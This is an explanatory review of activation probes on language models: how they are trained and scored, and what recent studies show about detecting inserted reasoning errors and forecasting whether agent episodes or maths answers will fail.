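# What activation probes can and cannot predict about a language model's behaviour and errors

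## What an activation probe is and how its predictions are scored

An activation probe is a small classifier that turns numbers from inside a running neural network into a score, such as the probability that the current task will fail. The network stays fixed while the classifier is trained. Researchers began using probes in the 2010s to find out what information a network holds and at which stage of its computation. A newer use is monitoring, in which a probe scores a language model's internal state at each step of a long task, and a high score stops the work or calls in a person.

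### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector of numbers for each token, and this vector is called the activation, or hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens yields 32,000 vectors. Anyone building a probe has to choose which vectors to use. The last token is a common choice, because its vector can carry information from all the text so far and the model's next token depends on it directly.

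Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear classifier probes under that name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, which studied image recognition. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the output vector of each layer of a trained network, without altering the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probes' error fell from 0.99 on the input to 0.31 at the last block. Each layer computes only from the one before it, so later layers cannot add information about the picture, but they can put it in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. A probe therefore measures how easily a simple classifier can predict a label from a layer's vector. The vector may also contain information that the probe cannot extract.

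### From episodes to a fitted probe

An agent is a language model that interacts with an environment in a loop. The model acts, for example by calling a tool or clicking a button, and takes the environment's response into account in its next action. Each action and the response to it make up a step. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the first step to success or failure.

One of the environments in *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy an item that matches a request. Each model tried 200 shopping tasks four times each, which made 800 episodes. Every failed episode was labelled 1 and every successful one 0. Because the label applies to the whole episode, a sensible search in step one is still labelled 1 if the agent buys the wrong shoes in step nine. A probe fitted to these labels can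 estimate whether the episode will fail, but it cannot learn whether the search was a mistake, because that requires labels for individual actions.

The next step is to turn each episode into a vector. Ruan and colleagues take the activation at the final token of the agent's action in a given round, at one layer, and fit a separate probe for each round on the episodes still running at that point. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, also try averaging activations over all tokens of the prompt. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, use activations at the last tokens of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. Small errors at this stage can make a probe useless. In one experiment in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), the software mistakenly inserted the start-of-text marker twice, and the probe on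 a Mistral model scored no better than guessing.

The numbers in an activation differ widely in scale, so the next step is to standardise them: for each of the several thousand positions in the vector, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Then comes the fitting. Logistic regression computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the standardised activation, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability of failure. A weighted sum of 0 gives p = 0.5, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives about 0.12. Fitting means choosing w and b so that p is high for failed episodes and low for successful ones. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models in the experiment, has 3,072 numbers per activation. With that many weights and at most 800 examples, logistic regression could fit the training data almost perfectly by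 chance, so Ruan and colleagues penalise large weights.

Researchers usually fit a probe at every layer and keep the one that scores best, which for Ruan and colleagues was layer 14, 20 or 28, depending on the model. But the best of thirty scores is partly luck, so if the same data are used both to pick the layer and to report the result, the reported score tends to be too high. Lugoloobi and colleagues avoid this by holding back a fifth of the training data, which they use to choose the layer, the token position and the strength of the penalty. They then evaluate on the test set once.

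### Why the test tasks must be new

Suppose an agent has tried one task eight times and failed seven. If a researcher randomly splits all episodes into training and test sets, most of these attempts land in the training set and one or two in the test set. The attempts share the same instructions and often the same opening moves, so their activations are similar. A probe can then give a test attempt a high score just because it resembles the training attempts, which looks like successful prediction. Splitting by task prevents this by keeping all attempts at a task in the same set. Ruan and colleagues do this throughout.

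Random splits inflate some scores much more than others. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports tests on questions about particular people. The AUROC (a ranking score where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect) of one probe, a small neural network, rose from 0.730 to 0.904 when questions about the same person could appear in both the training and test data. A different method, tested on the same material, gained less than 0.03 on each of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Goel and colleagues compared ordinary and grouped splits for their own probes and found differences of at most 0.003. An overall score can also hide a drop in one domain. In the audit *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), 68% of test cases shared a source rule with the training data. Removing them barely changed the overall AUROC (0.956 and 0.962), but in one legal domain it fell from 0.909 to 0.731. That drop is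 uncertain because only 31 cases remained in the domain.

Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* describes a dataset of near-identical pairs with opposite labels. A random split put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, and accuracy at one layer fell to 0.244, well below chance. Keeping the pairs together gave 0.56. Since nobody can tell in advance how leakage will affect a score, it is sensible always to split by task, before doing anything else. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), which deals with ordinary tabular data, gives the general rule that every operation that depends on the data, including standardisation, should be fitted on the training part alone.

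### AUROC and what it leaves open

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the share of failure-success pairs in which the probe gives the failure the higher score, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe has scored five episodes. Two failed, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three succeeded, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each failure with each success gives six pairs. The failure at 0.9 scores higher than all three successes, and the failure at 0.4 scores higher than all but the one at 0.6. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The choice of pairs matters, because comparing a failure on a hard task with a success on an easy one is a different test from comparing two attempts at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh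 and colleagues, 2026) is built around this distinction.

Only the order of the scores enters the calculation. Divide all five by ten and the AUROC is still 0.83, although an alarm set to go off at 0.5 would now stay silent for ever. To act on the scores, somebody must pick a threshold, and then other measures come into play. Recall is the share of failures that set off the alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of successes that set it off. Precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be failures. For the five episodes above, three possible thresholds give the following:

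| Alarm at or above | Scores flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| 0.35 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

Every row describes the same probe, with the same AUROC. Whether the top row is better than the middle one depends on how harmful a missed failure is compared with a needless alarm, which varies with the deployment. Goel and colleagues therefore set their thresholds in a separate step. One threshold maximises recall minus the false-positive rate, and another is set so that only about 1% of error-free cases trigger it. Ruan and colleagues, whose alarm ends the episode, fix the share of would-be successes that must be allowed to finish and derive the threshold from it. They call this share success recall, and with a single alarm it equals one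 minus the false-positive rate. Recall in the table, by contrast, refers to failures.

The base rate is the share of failures among all the episodes the probe monitors, here two in five. Recall is calculated only from failures and the false-positive rate only from successes, so a change in the base rate affects neither, provided that the new failures and successes resemble the old. It does change precision. Failure is common in agent benchmarks, with between 52% and 83% of episodes failing in the three main collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analyse. In a service where one episode in a hundred fails, a much larger share of the same probe's alarms would be false at the same threshold.

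The last property is calibration. A probe is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the episodes it scores near 0.7 end in failure. AUROC cannot detect miscalibration, because dividing every score by ten leaves it unchanged. Miscalibration is harmless for some purposes, but Lugoloobi and colleagues need accurate probabilities because they want to send each question to the model with the best value, defined as the predicted chance of success minus a weighted cost. They use Platt scaling, which fits a second, very small logistic model from the raw scores to the observed outcomes on held-out data. This correction depends on the base rate in that data, so it needs checking when the mix of tasks changes.

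### Readable information and used information

If a probe does well on new tasks, this shows only that a classifier of its kind can predict the label from the activations at that layer and position.

A probe with a high score may be detecting something that merely correlates with the property its label names. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) presents a way to detect part of this problem. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to label words by part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then built a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but much better at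 memorising, so its high score was weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. This difference is a large part of the case for simple probes.

In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) pointed out that random tags suit properties of single words and that it was less clear how to extend them beyond these. Later work has developed controls for other properties. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a patch, a hidden state copied into another computation, will succeed. Patches from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes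 in the main analysis beat that control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

A cruder check is to predict the same label without using activations. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered once with no random sampling, the linear probe scored 0.84, and a predictor that used only the number of words in the question scored 0.61. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B under the same conditions, the probe scored 0.68 and the word-count predictor scored 0.73. Without the word-count comparison, the probe's 0.68 might have been taken as modest evidence that it had detected something internal to the model.

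A high probe score also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Belinkov attributes this to the procedure, since the probe and the model are trained separately and the probe's score doesn't depend on what the model does with its activations. Later layers may not use what the probe finds. Testing for use requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a method that removes the probe's direction from the activation, in the simplest case by replacing h with h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w, and then checks whether the model's behaviour changes. High probing accuracy did not guarantee a change. The original removal procedure was rather imprecise, though. According to *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), in two of three cases it disturbed the model's main task less than deleting random directions did, while two newer procedures passed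 that check. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that even a clean removal with no effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because the model may hold the same information in a second place.

This matters less for a monitor than for a theory of how the model works. Barez and colleagues accept probes for detection and triage because a filter needs the information to be present but can do without the mechanism. A correlate of the property works as well as the property itself while the correlation lasts. But the correlation can break when the tasks, the model or the prompts change, and a score on familiar data can't show in advance that it will.

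### The five parts of a probe claim

"The probe predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.8" is thus an unfinished sentence. It needs the label, the moment of reading, the group of cases within which the comparison runs, the range of tasks and models, and the decision that the score is to serve. Two of the studies above, both of which could be summed up as predicting failure from activations, differ on every one of them:

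| | Ruan and colleagues | Lugoloobi and colleagues, mathematics routing |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The episode ends in failure | The most frequent of five sampled answers is correct |
| Moment of reading | After the agent's action, in each of the first six rounds | Before the first token of the answer |
| Comparison group | Failed and successful episodes, across many tasks | Solved and unsolved questions |
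| Range | Mainly a crafting game and a simulated shop; three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | Competition and school mathematics; three models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort |
| Decision | Whether to abort the run | Which model should get the question |

A result for one column is no evidence for the other, and it may not hold even when conditions change within the same column. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted probes for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI whose reasoning effort the user can set. With the same model weights and mathematics benchmarks, the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high.

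## Recognising an error and predicting its consequences

A probe that detects an error in the context and a probe that predicts a wrong final answer need different labels. The error is already in the text when the probe runs, but whether the final answer is wrong depends on what the model does afterwards.

Suppose a model is working out the cost of a school trip. Twelve tickets at $15 come to $180, but the transcript gives $190, and the model must now add $60 for the bus. It may write 190 + 60 = 250, which is wrong, or it may multiply 12 by 15 again and reach the correct total of $240. A probe at the last token of the prompt reads an activation that the model computes from the prompt alone, before it writes either answer. If the model samples two answers, one of them 250 and the other 240, that activation is the same for both, so no probe at that token can give them different scores. At most,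 the probe can estimate how often this prompt leads to a wrong answer, and it needs labels for the answers to learn to do that.

Write E for an error in the context and F for a wrong final answer. Then

P(F) = P(F | E) · P(E) + P(F | no E) · P(no E).

An error detector estimates the probability that an error has occurred, P(E). The probability that an error leads to a wrong answer, P(F | E), is a separate quantity that varies greatly.

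### How often an error reaches the answer

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured something close to P(F | E). They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. These are the shares of continuations that ended in a wrong answer:

| Model | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) |
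|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Every continuation counted in the table contains an inserted error, so a perfect error detector would flag them all. Yet the answer is wrong in about 3% of cases in one cell and 66% in another. The figure for Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. In a random sample, two human annotators found wrong answers in 24% of cases, while the study's own labels gave 44%, mostly because the automatic scoring had marked correct answers as wrong. The annotators still found a gap between easy and hard tasks, with 15% wrong on MMLU and none on GSM8K.

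The consequences of an error also depend on the model. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), a mathematical error in an intermediate step cut the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B by 56% and that of the much larger Qwen3 235B by 3%.

Recovery may leave no sign in the written reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of several models. In 55% to 78% of GSM8K cases, three DeepSeek-R1 models ended their reasoning on a wrong value and then gave the correct final answer. Phan and colleagues also paired clean and corrupted runs on the same question, keeping only pairs in which both final answers were correct. A linear probe on the activations of the final answers distinguished corrupted runs from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in all four models. A failure alarm based on that probe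 would have stopped corrupted runs that all ended correctly.

Errors that a model makes by itself have different consequences from inserted ones. Without any insertion, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model ended its reasoning on a wrong value in 17.5% of GSM8K questions, and its final answer was also wrong in about nine out of ten of those cases. Recognising a wrong conclusion would therefore have been a good way to predict a wrong answer. P(F | E) measured with inserted errors may be far too low for a model's own errors, at least for those still present at the end of the reasoning.

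### Detection and failure prediction with one probe

Goel and colleagues tested a single probe on both tasks. A program generated 500 arithmetic problems from twelve templates, each with two to four linked calculations, or hops. Every problem has a clean version. In the corrupted versions, the program replaced the answer to one hop with a wrong value and recalculated the later hops from it. This produced 1,400 traces: 500 clean, 500 with an error at the first hop, 250 at the second and 150 at the third. The errors were of five types:

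- a value that is too high by one
- a wrong operator, such as plus instead of times
- a wrong unit, such as hours instead of minutes
- a value ten times too large
- a percentage taken from the wrong side, such as 70% instead of 30%

The main comparison pairs a clean context with a corrupted one that differs only in the answer to the first hop. Because both contain the same problem, the probe cannot separate them by recognising hard problems. With s for the probe's score, the two measures are

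AUROC(detection) = P[ s(corrupted) > s(clean) ]

AUROC(failure) = P[ s(degraded) > s(recovered) ].

The failure measure uses only corrupted traces. A trace counts as degraded if the model's final answer is wrong even though the same model solved the clean version. Goel and colleagues fitted the probe to the corruption label, chose the best layer for detection and then calculated both measures. The last column gives the best detection score among six signals based on token probabilities.

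| Model | Detection, last token | Detection, average over tokens | Failure | Best token-probability signal, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.49 | 0.574 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.53 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.47 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning mode | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.694 |

The probe finds nearly all the corrupted contexts, and its score carries almost no information about which of them will spoil the answer.

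The standard models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, which affects how to read the failure column. By the label's formula, a corrupted trace doesn't count as degraded if the model fails the problem with or without the inserted error, so it is placed in the comparison group with the true recoveries. The label therefore records only whether the error ruined an answer that would otherwise have been right, while a monitor usually has to predict whether the answer will be wrong for any reason.

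The number of degraded traces was also small. The behavioural results cover 258 traces per model, and Qwen3-4B's accuracies are consistent with 86 problems in each of three conditions, with 25 correct answers on clean problems. If the failure measure used the same problems once each, at most 25 traces could count as degraded. With 25 degraded traces and 61 others, a score with no predictive value would fall between about 0.36 and 0.64 in 95% of repetitions. The result for one model is therefore compatible with a weak signal, but a strong signal is unlikely because the results for all five models fall between 0.47 and 0.53.

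Goel and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the persistence of the probe's signal would predict failure better than its peak. Persistence is the fraction of hops at which the score exceeds the alarm threshold, and the peak is the highest score at any hop. An error that the model corrects might set off the alarm once, while one that it carries forward might set it off at every hop. Neither measure separated degraded from recovered traces in any model, and Goel and colleagues report the hypothesis as refuted. Saturation may explain this result. The probe raised an alarm on 96% to 100% of corrupted traces, so its scores were high whether or not the model recovered.

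Asking the models was no better. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score from 0 to 10, the answers clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the error rates at the two ends were indistinguishable. None of the four standard models hedged in any of its 258 traces. Stated confidence was more informative in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026), where it separated wrong from correct solutions to mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.674, although average confidence was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

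Goel and colleagues got little more from token probabilities. Peak entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens at its least certain point, scored 0.500 on both tasks for both Llama models. The margin between the two most likely tokens scored 0.585 and 0.621 at predicting failure on these models, slightly better than the probe, but there were so few failures that the difference may be due to chance.

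Turning on Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode barely changed error detection, but accuracy on corrupted problems fell from 27.9% to 1.2%. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the internal signal persists when the output gets worse. The result is weaker evidence that the model mishandles errors in particular, because accuracy on clean problems also fell, from 29.1% to 12.8%. Outputs on corrupted problems averaged 89.5 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model, so a limit on output length may have contributed to the drop.

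### What the detector may be picking up

The way the signal builds up across layers gives some reason to doubt that the models recognise the error as an error. The paper's title, *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, implies that they do.

Layer 0 is the embedding layer, where a token's vector depends only on which token it is. The last token is the same in clean and corrupted prompts, so the last-token probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.500 there. At layer 1 the AUROC rises by between 0.38 and 0.41, which is most of the total gain. A single layer can move information about an earlier number to the last position, but it seems unlikely that it can also redo the calculation and compare the results. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied three-digit addition in Gemma 2 2B. Probes recovered the numbers to be added almost perfectly at layer 5, but recovered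 the first digit of the correct sum with high accuracy only in much deeper layers. If the Qwen and Llama models work similarly, a signal at layer 1 appears too early to come from checking the arithmetic.

The probe on averaged activations raises a more serious problem, because it already reaches about 0.91 at layer 0. The average of the embeddings there depends on how often each token appears, not on the order of the tokens, so token counts alone must separate most corrupted texts from clean ones. This is plausible because the program that generates the problems draws prices, rates and percentages from fixed lists. Certain correct values probably recur, and multiplying one by 10 or 60 makes it longer. The layer 0 score doesn't fit the explanation Goel and colleagues give, that later tokens come after the network has processed the corruption, because no processing has taken place at that layer.

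One of the two controls for surface cues splits the data by problem. This barely changed the scores and rules out memorisation of individual problems as the explanation for them, but the training and test problems still come from the same twelve templates and lists of numbers.

For the other control, Goel and colleagues trained the probe on four error types and tested it on the fifth. Detection stayed above 0.91 for every model and type. Errors of plus one are the hardest case because 181 looks much like 180, but the probe still scored between 0.916 and 0.992 on them when they were left out of training. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't rely on extra zeros or some other mark of a single error type. But the clean traces came from the same pool in every split, so the probe could have learned what correct values look like in these templates and flagged everything else. That cue would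 transfer to any new error type.

Neither control rules out this possibility, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some surface cues correlate with the label by construction. A text-only classifier tested on the same splits would show how much of the detection score depends on activations. Testing the probe on new templates with different number ranges would show whether the score stays high outside this generator. Without those tests, the 0.98 supports only the claim that the probe recognises wrong values inserted by this program. If the probe works partly by picking out unusual numbers, that would help explain why it fails to predict the outcome, since how unusual a number is doesn't indicate whether the model will recalculate.

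### Training a probe on failure

Goel and colleagues did not train a probe on the failure label. Their near-chance result therefore applies only to the direction in activation space that best separates corrupted from clean contexts. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers, h₁, which is high whenever the context contains an error, and h₂, which is high when the model is about to recalculate. A probe trained to detect corruption would put all its weight on h₁ and fail to predict the outcome, but a probe trained on outcomes could use h₂.

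Jia and Mu come closest to running the missing experiment. They inserted an error into every continuation, used only questions the model had previously solved, and trained probes directly to predict whether the error led to a wrong answer. The linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.78 on Gemma, where chance is 0.5, but this score pools datasets with very different failure rates. The published accuracies imply that Gemma silently bypassed the inserted step in about 67% of the probe's 2,000 examples, which fits a sample with roughly half its questions from GSM8K. In such a sample, a probe that identified only which dataset a question came from would reach about 0.77. The probe may have learned more than that, but the pooled AUROC cannot show it.

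Yuan and colleagues trained their probe on wrong final answers, without inserting errors. Applied to the last token of a finished solution, it scored 0.953 on 200 new problems with Qwen2.5-3B, and between 0.72 and 0.85 with four other models. The probe separated correct from wrong solutions less well when they compared solutions to the same problem. The average difference ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations across four models, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54 to 0.69 if the scores follow normal distributions. The probe therefore picks up some information about the particular attempt, but much of its overall score comes from differences between problems.

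Another model's activations can sometimes predict errors as well as those of the model under test. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model given the same question. In mathematics, the other model's activations worked as well, even on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. On factual questions where the two models differed in this way, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%. A probe that predicts mathematical failure from the question alone may therefore be estimating the question's difficulty, which any capable reader could also estimate.

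Changing a probe's training target can reverse how it ranks two groups of solutions. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sampled new continuations from points along wrong solutions by Qwen3 models. Some solutions stayed recoverable to the end, while others became unrecoverable partway through. At 8 billion parameters, a probe trained on final correctness scored the unrecoverable solution higher in 76% of pairs. A probe trained on the same activations to predict how often continuations from a wrong solution succeeded did so in 40%. The training procedures differed in other ways, so the labels may not be the whole cause. Still, a probe's failure to separate two groups is poor evidence that they cannot be separated using the activations. The final-correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for a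 classifier that used only eleven features of the text.

Training a probe directly on the outcome works better when little can happen between reading the activations and the outcome. Sun and colleagues' best detectors used activations at the equals sign to predict with more than 90% accuracy whether Gemma would get the first digit of a sum right. The digit follows immediately, so the model has no chance to recover. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), a probe predicted whether an intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it, and its predictions improved closer to the answer. A failure probe on Goel and colleagues' data might therefore score above 0.5, especially if it read activations after the model had begun the next calculation. Its training set would need many more solvable problems.

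### Settled agents, right and wrong

The same distinction applies to states other than error. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for an internal sign that an agent has settled on a course. Their agent, built on Llama-3.1-70B, answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires searching for several pieces of evidence. It tried each question ten times with random sampling. For every pair of runs on a question, Mehta and Datta calculated the cosine similarity of the activations at the end of step four, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way:

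similarity = average over pairs of runs i, j of (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖).

Questions with higher similarity had runs of more uniform length. Similarity correlated at −0.35 with relative variation in the number of steps, and the correlation was also negative for two other models and on a second benchmark. Using three partial runs, a monitor could distinguish questions with stable behaviour from those with variable behaviour, with an average AUROC of 0.81.

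Similarity did not indicate whether the agent had settled on the right answer. Average similarity was 0.903 on the 62 questions the agent answered correctly in at least 80% of runs, and 0.932 on the 21 questions it answered correctly in at most 20% of runs, where it mostly repeated the same wrong answer. The groups overlap, and the difference isn't statistically significant. Mehta and Datta call this comparison descriptive because they defined the groups after the fact and a non-significant difference does not prove equality.

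Linear probes trained on the correctness of individual runs scored between 0.34 and 0.56. This is a weak test of whether activations can separate right from wrong runs of the same question, because only 13 questions had both. Of the others, 64 were correct in all ten runs and 23 in none.

Even the link between activations and stable behaviour may be weak evidence about the agent's internal processing, because runs that retrieve the same documents have similar inputs, and similar inputs produce similar activations. The word overlap between the retrieved texts predicted stability better than the activations did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta controlled for this overlap, the activations no longer helped predict stability. On hard questions, the activations were not linked to stability even before this control (−0.02, against −0.57 on easy ones).

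In a prompting experiment that kept the earlier context fixed, Mehta and Datta told the agent at step three to commit to a strategy, or gave it neutral filler text of the same length. The instruction made the activations more similar and reduced the variation in run length by 28% relative to the filler. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction and 90.2% with the filler, a difference that chance could easily explain. The agent still gave consistently wrong answers to the four questions it had consistently answered wrongly without any added text.

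## Forecasting that an episode will fail

A probe trained on outcome labels can forecast failure much better than chance, in some cases before the model has generated any text. The evidence covers mathematics questions, tasks in simulated households and shops, and coding sessions that often run past fifty steps. Nearly all of it compares failures on some tasks with successes on others.

### Before the first token of an answer

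Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes to forecast, before the model starts its answer, whether it will succeed on mathematics and programming questions. Each question has a single label, so the results show how well the probes distinguish between questions, not between separate attempts at the same question.

In eight of nine mathematics settings, the linear probe beat two predictors that used only the question's text, one based on its length and the other on which words it contained. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with majority voting, the probe scored 0.85 and the better text predictor 0.69. The probe's advantage was smaller on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, which suggests that much of what it can forecast about these problems can be predicted from their wording. There, the probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 0.91 and the word-based predictor 0.86, while for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1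 model the probe scored 0.81 and the word-based predictor 0.83.

The linear probe for GPT-OSS-20B, as already noted, gets worse when the model reasons for longer. These are its AUROCs beside those of the other predictors:

| Reasoning effort | Share of questions solved | Linear probe | Small neural network | Words in the question | Length of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
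| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The linear probe may do worse with longer reasoning mostly because a stronger model fails less often, and the remaining failures are hard to predict from the question by any method. The two text predictors also decline, although reasoning effort can't change a question's wording, and the linear probe's lead over the word-based predictor narrows only from 0.10 to 0.06. This explanation is simpler than that of Lugoloobi and colleagues, who conclude that longer reasoning makes the success signal harder for a linear probe to read. They take the neural network's 0.76 as a sign that the signal survives in a nonlinear form.

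The neural network's recovery may be due to chance. The scores average three benchmarks, one of which, AIME 2025, has only 30 questions. At high effort the model solved all but two of these (93.3%), so if the benchmarks count equally, a third of the average depends on how the probe ranked those two failures. The study also tested the probes on 2,975 competition problems, where they predicted the share of sampled answers that were correct. From low to high effort, the linear probe's rank correlation with the true share fell from 0.58 to 0.40, and the network's fell from 0.44 to 0.11.

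These competition problems come with difficulty ratings calculated from secondary-school students' results. Linear probes predicted these ratings more accurately than they predicted the models' own success rates, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 against 0.40 to 0.64. But at every level of effort, the probe for GPT-OSS's own success predicted which problems GPT-OSS would miss better than the student ratings did. The probe therefore contains some information about this model's errors that is not explained by how hard people find the problems.

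Forecasts of this quality can already be useful. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues' router chose among five model configurations and matched the strongest one's accuracy at about 70% lower cost.

### In the first rounds of an agent's episode

A forecast made from the prompt cannot use anything that happens during the attempt. An agent produces new evidence in every round, and Ruan and colleagues measured how quickly that evidence becomes useful. Besides WebShop, they used TextCraft, a text game in which the agent must craft a target item by following recipes that depend on one another. Their agents tried 100 TextCraft tasks eight times each, with at most 20 rounds per attempt, compared with ten in WebShop. They tested three models in each environment, which gave six model-environment pairings of 800 episodes each.

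In two of the TextCraft pairings, the probe forecast well after a single action, with a round-one AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. Good forecasts took longer in WebShop. For Qwen3-1.7B, the AUROC was 0.591 after the first round, 0.896 by the third and more than 0.92 later. For Llama-3.2-3B, it stayed near chance until after round two. This may be because a crafting agent has the recipes from the start, while a shopping agent doesn't know what the shop stocks until its first search returns results.

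Each round's score covers only the episodes still running, so scores may change between rounds partly because the sample changes. Over a third of all episodes end within two rounds, although this is less of a concern in WebShop, where episodes last longer.

Ruan and colleagues split the data by task, but they ranked attempts at different tasks together. If the round-one AUROC covers all 800 episodes, at most one failure-success pair in 100 comes from attempts at the same task in TextCraft, and at most one in 200 in WebShop. The score therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons between different tasks, some of which are harder than others.

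The early signal also appeared in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household in which the agent has to find objects and, for example, clean them or put them away. Ruan and colleagues recorded 477 attempts at 120 tasks with each of two models. Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded in 250 attempts, and its probe had an AUROC of 0.815. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 106, and its probe had an AUROC of 0.764. This was again a comparison across tasks. The probes were fitted on ALFWorld episodes, and Ruan and colleagues did not test whether a probe fitted in one environment works in another.

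### Comparison with visible behaviour

Activations are only worth the trouble if they add something to what anyone can see from outside. Ruan and colleagues compared their probe with a logistic regression on five cheap behavioural features:

- the average log-probability of the tokens in the current action
- the same average over earlier rounds
- the number of tokens the agent has just generated
- the length of the text so far
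- the number of earlier rounds in which the environment returned an error message

They report that this behavioural predictor is barely better than chance in round one and becomes informative around rounds three and four. In round one, the probe already scores at least as high as the behavioural predictor does in any round.

Ruan and colleagues tested whether activations and behavioural features complement each other. They put each predictor into the same early-stopping procedure and measured the share of generated tokens it saved at a success recall of 95%. For Qwen3-1.7B in WebShop, the probe saved 41.6% and the behavioural predictor 9.9%. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, the figures were 42.2% and 24.8%. A predictor that used both activations and behavioural features did no better than the probe alone in any of the six pairings of model and environment.

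A small benefit from the behavioural features would be easy to miss in the token savings, because the combined predictor's savings in these two pairings had a standard deviation of 12 to 16 percentage points across random splits. The five features also don't describe the task or what the agent did. In round one, the activation can contain the whole task description, while the behavioural predictor has little more than a few lengths and probabilities. The result is good evidence that these five features add little to a probe, but a text classifier that reads the task and the transcript would be a stronger baseline.

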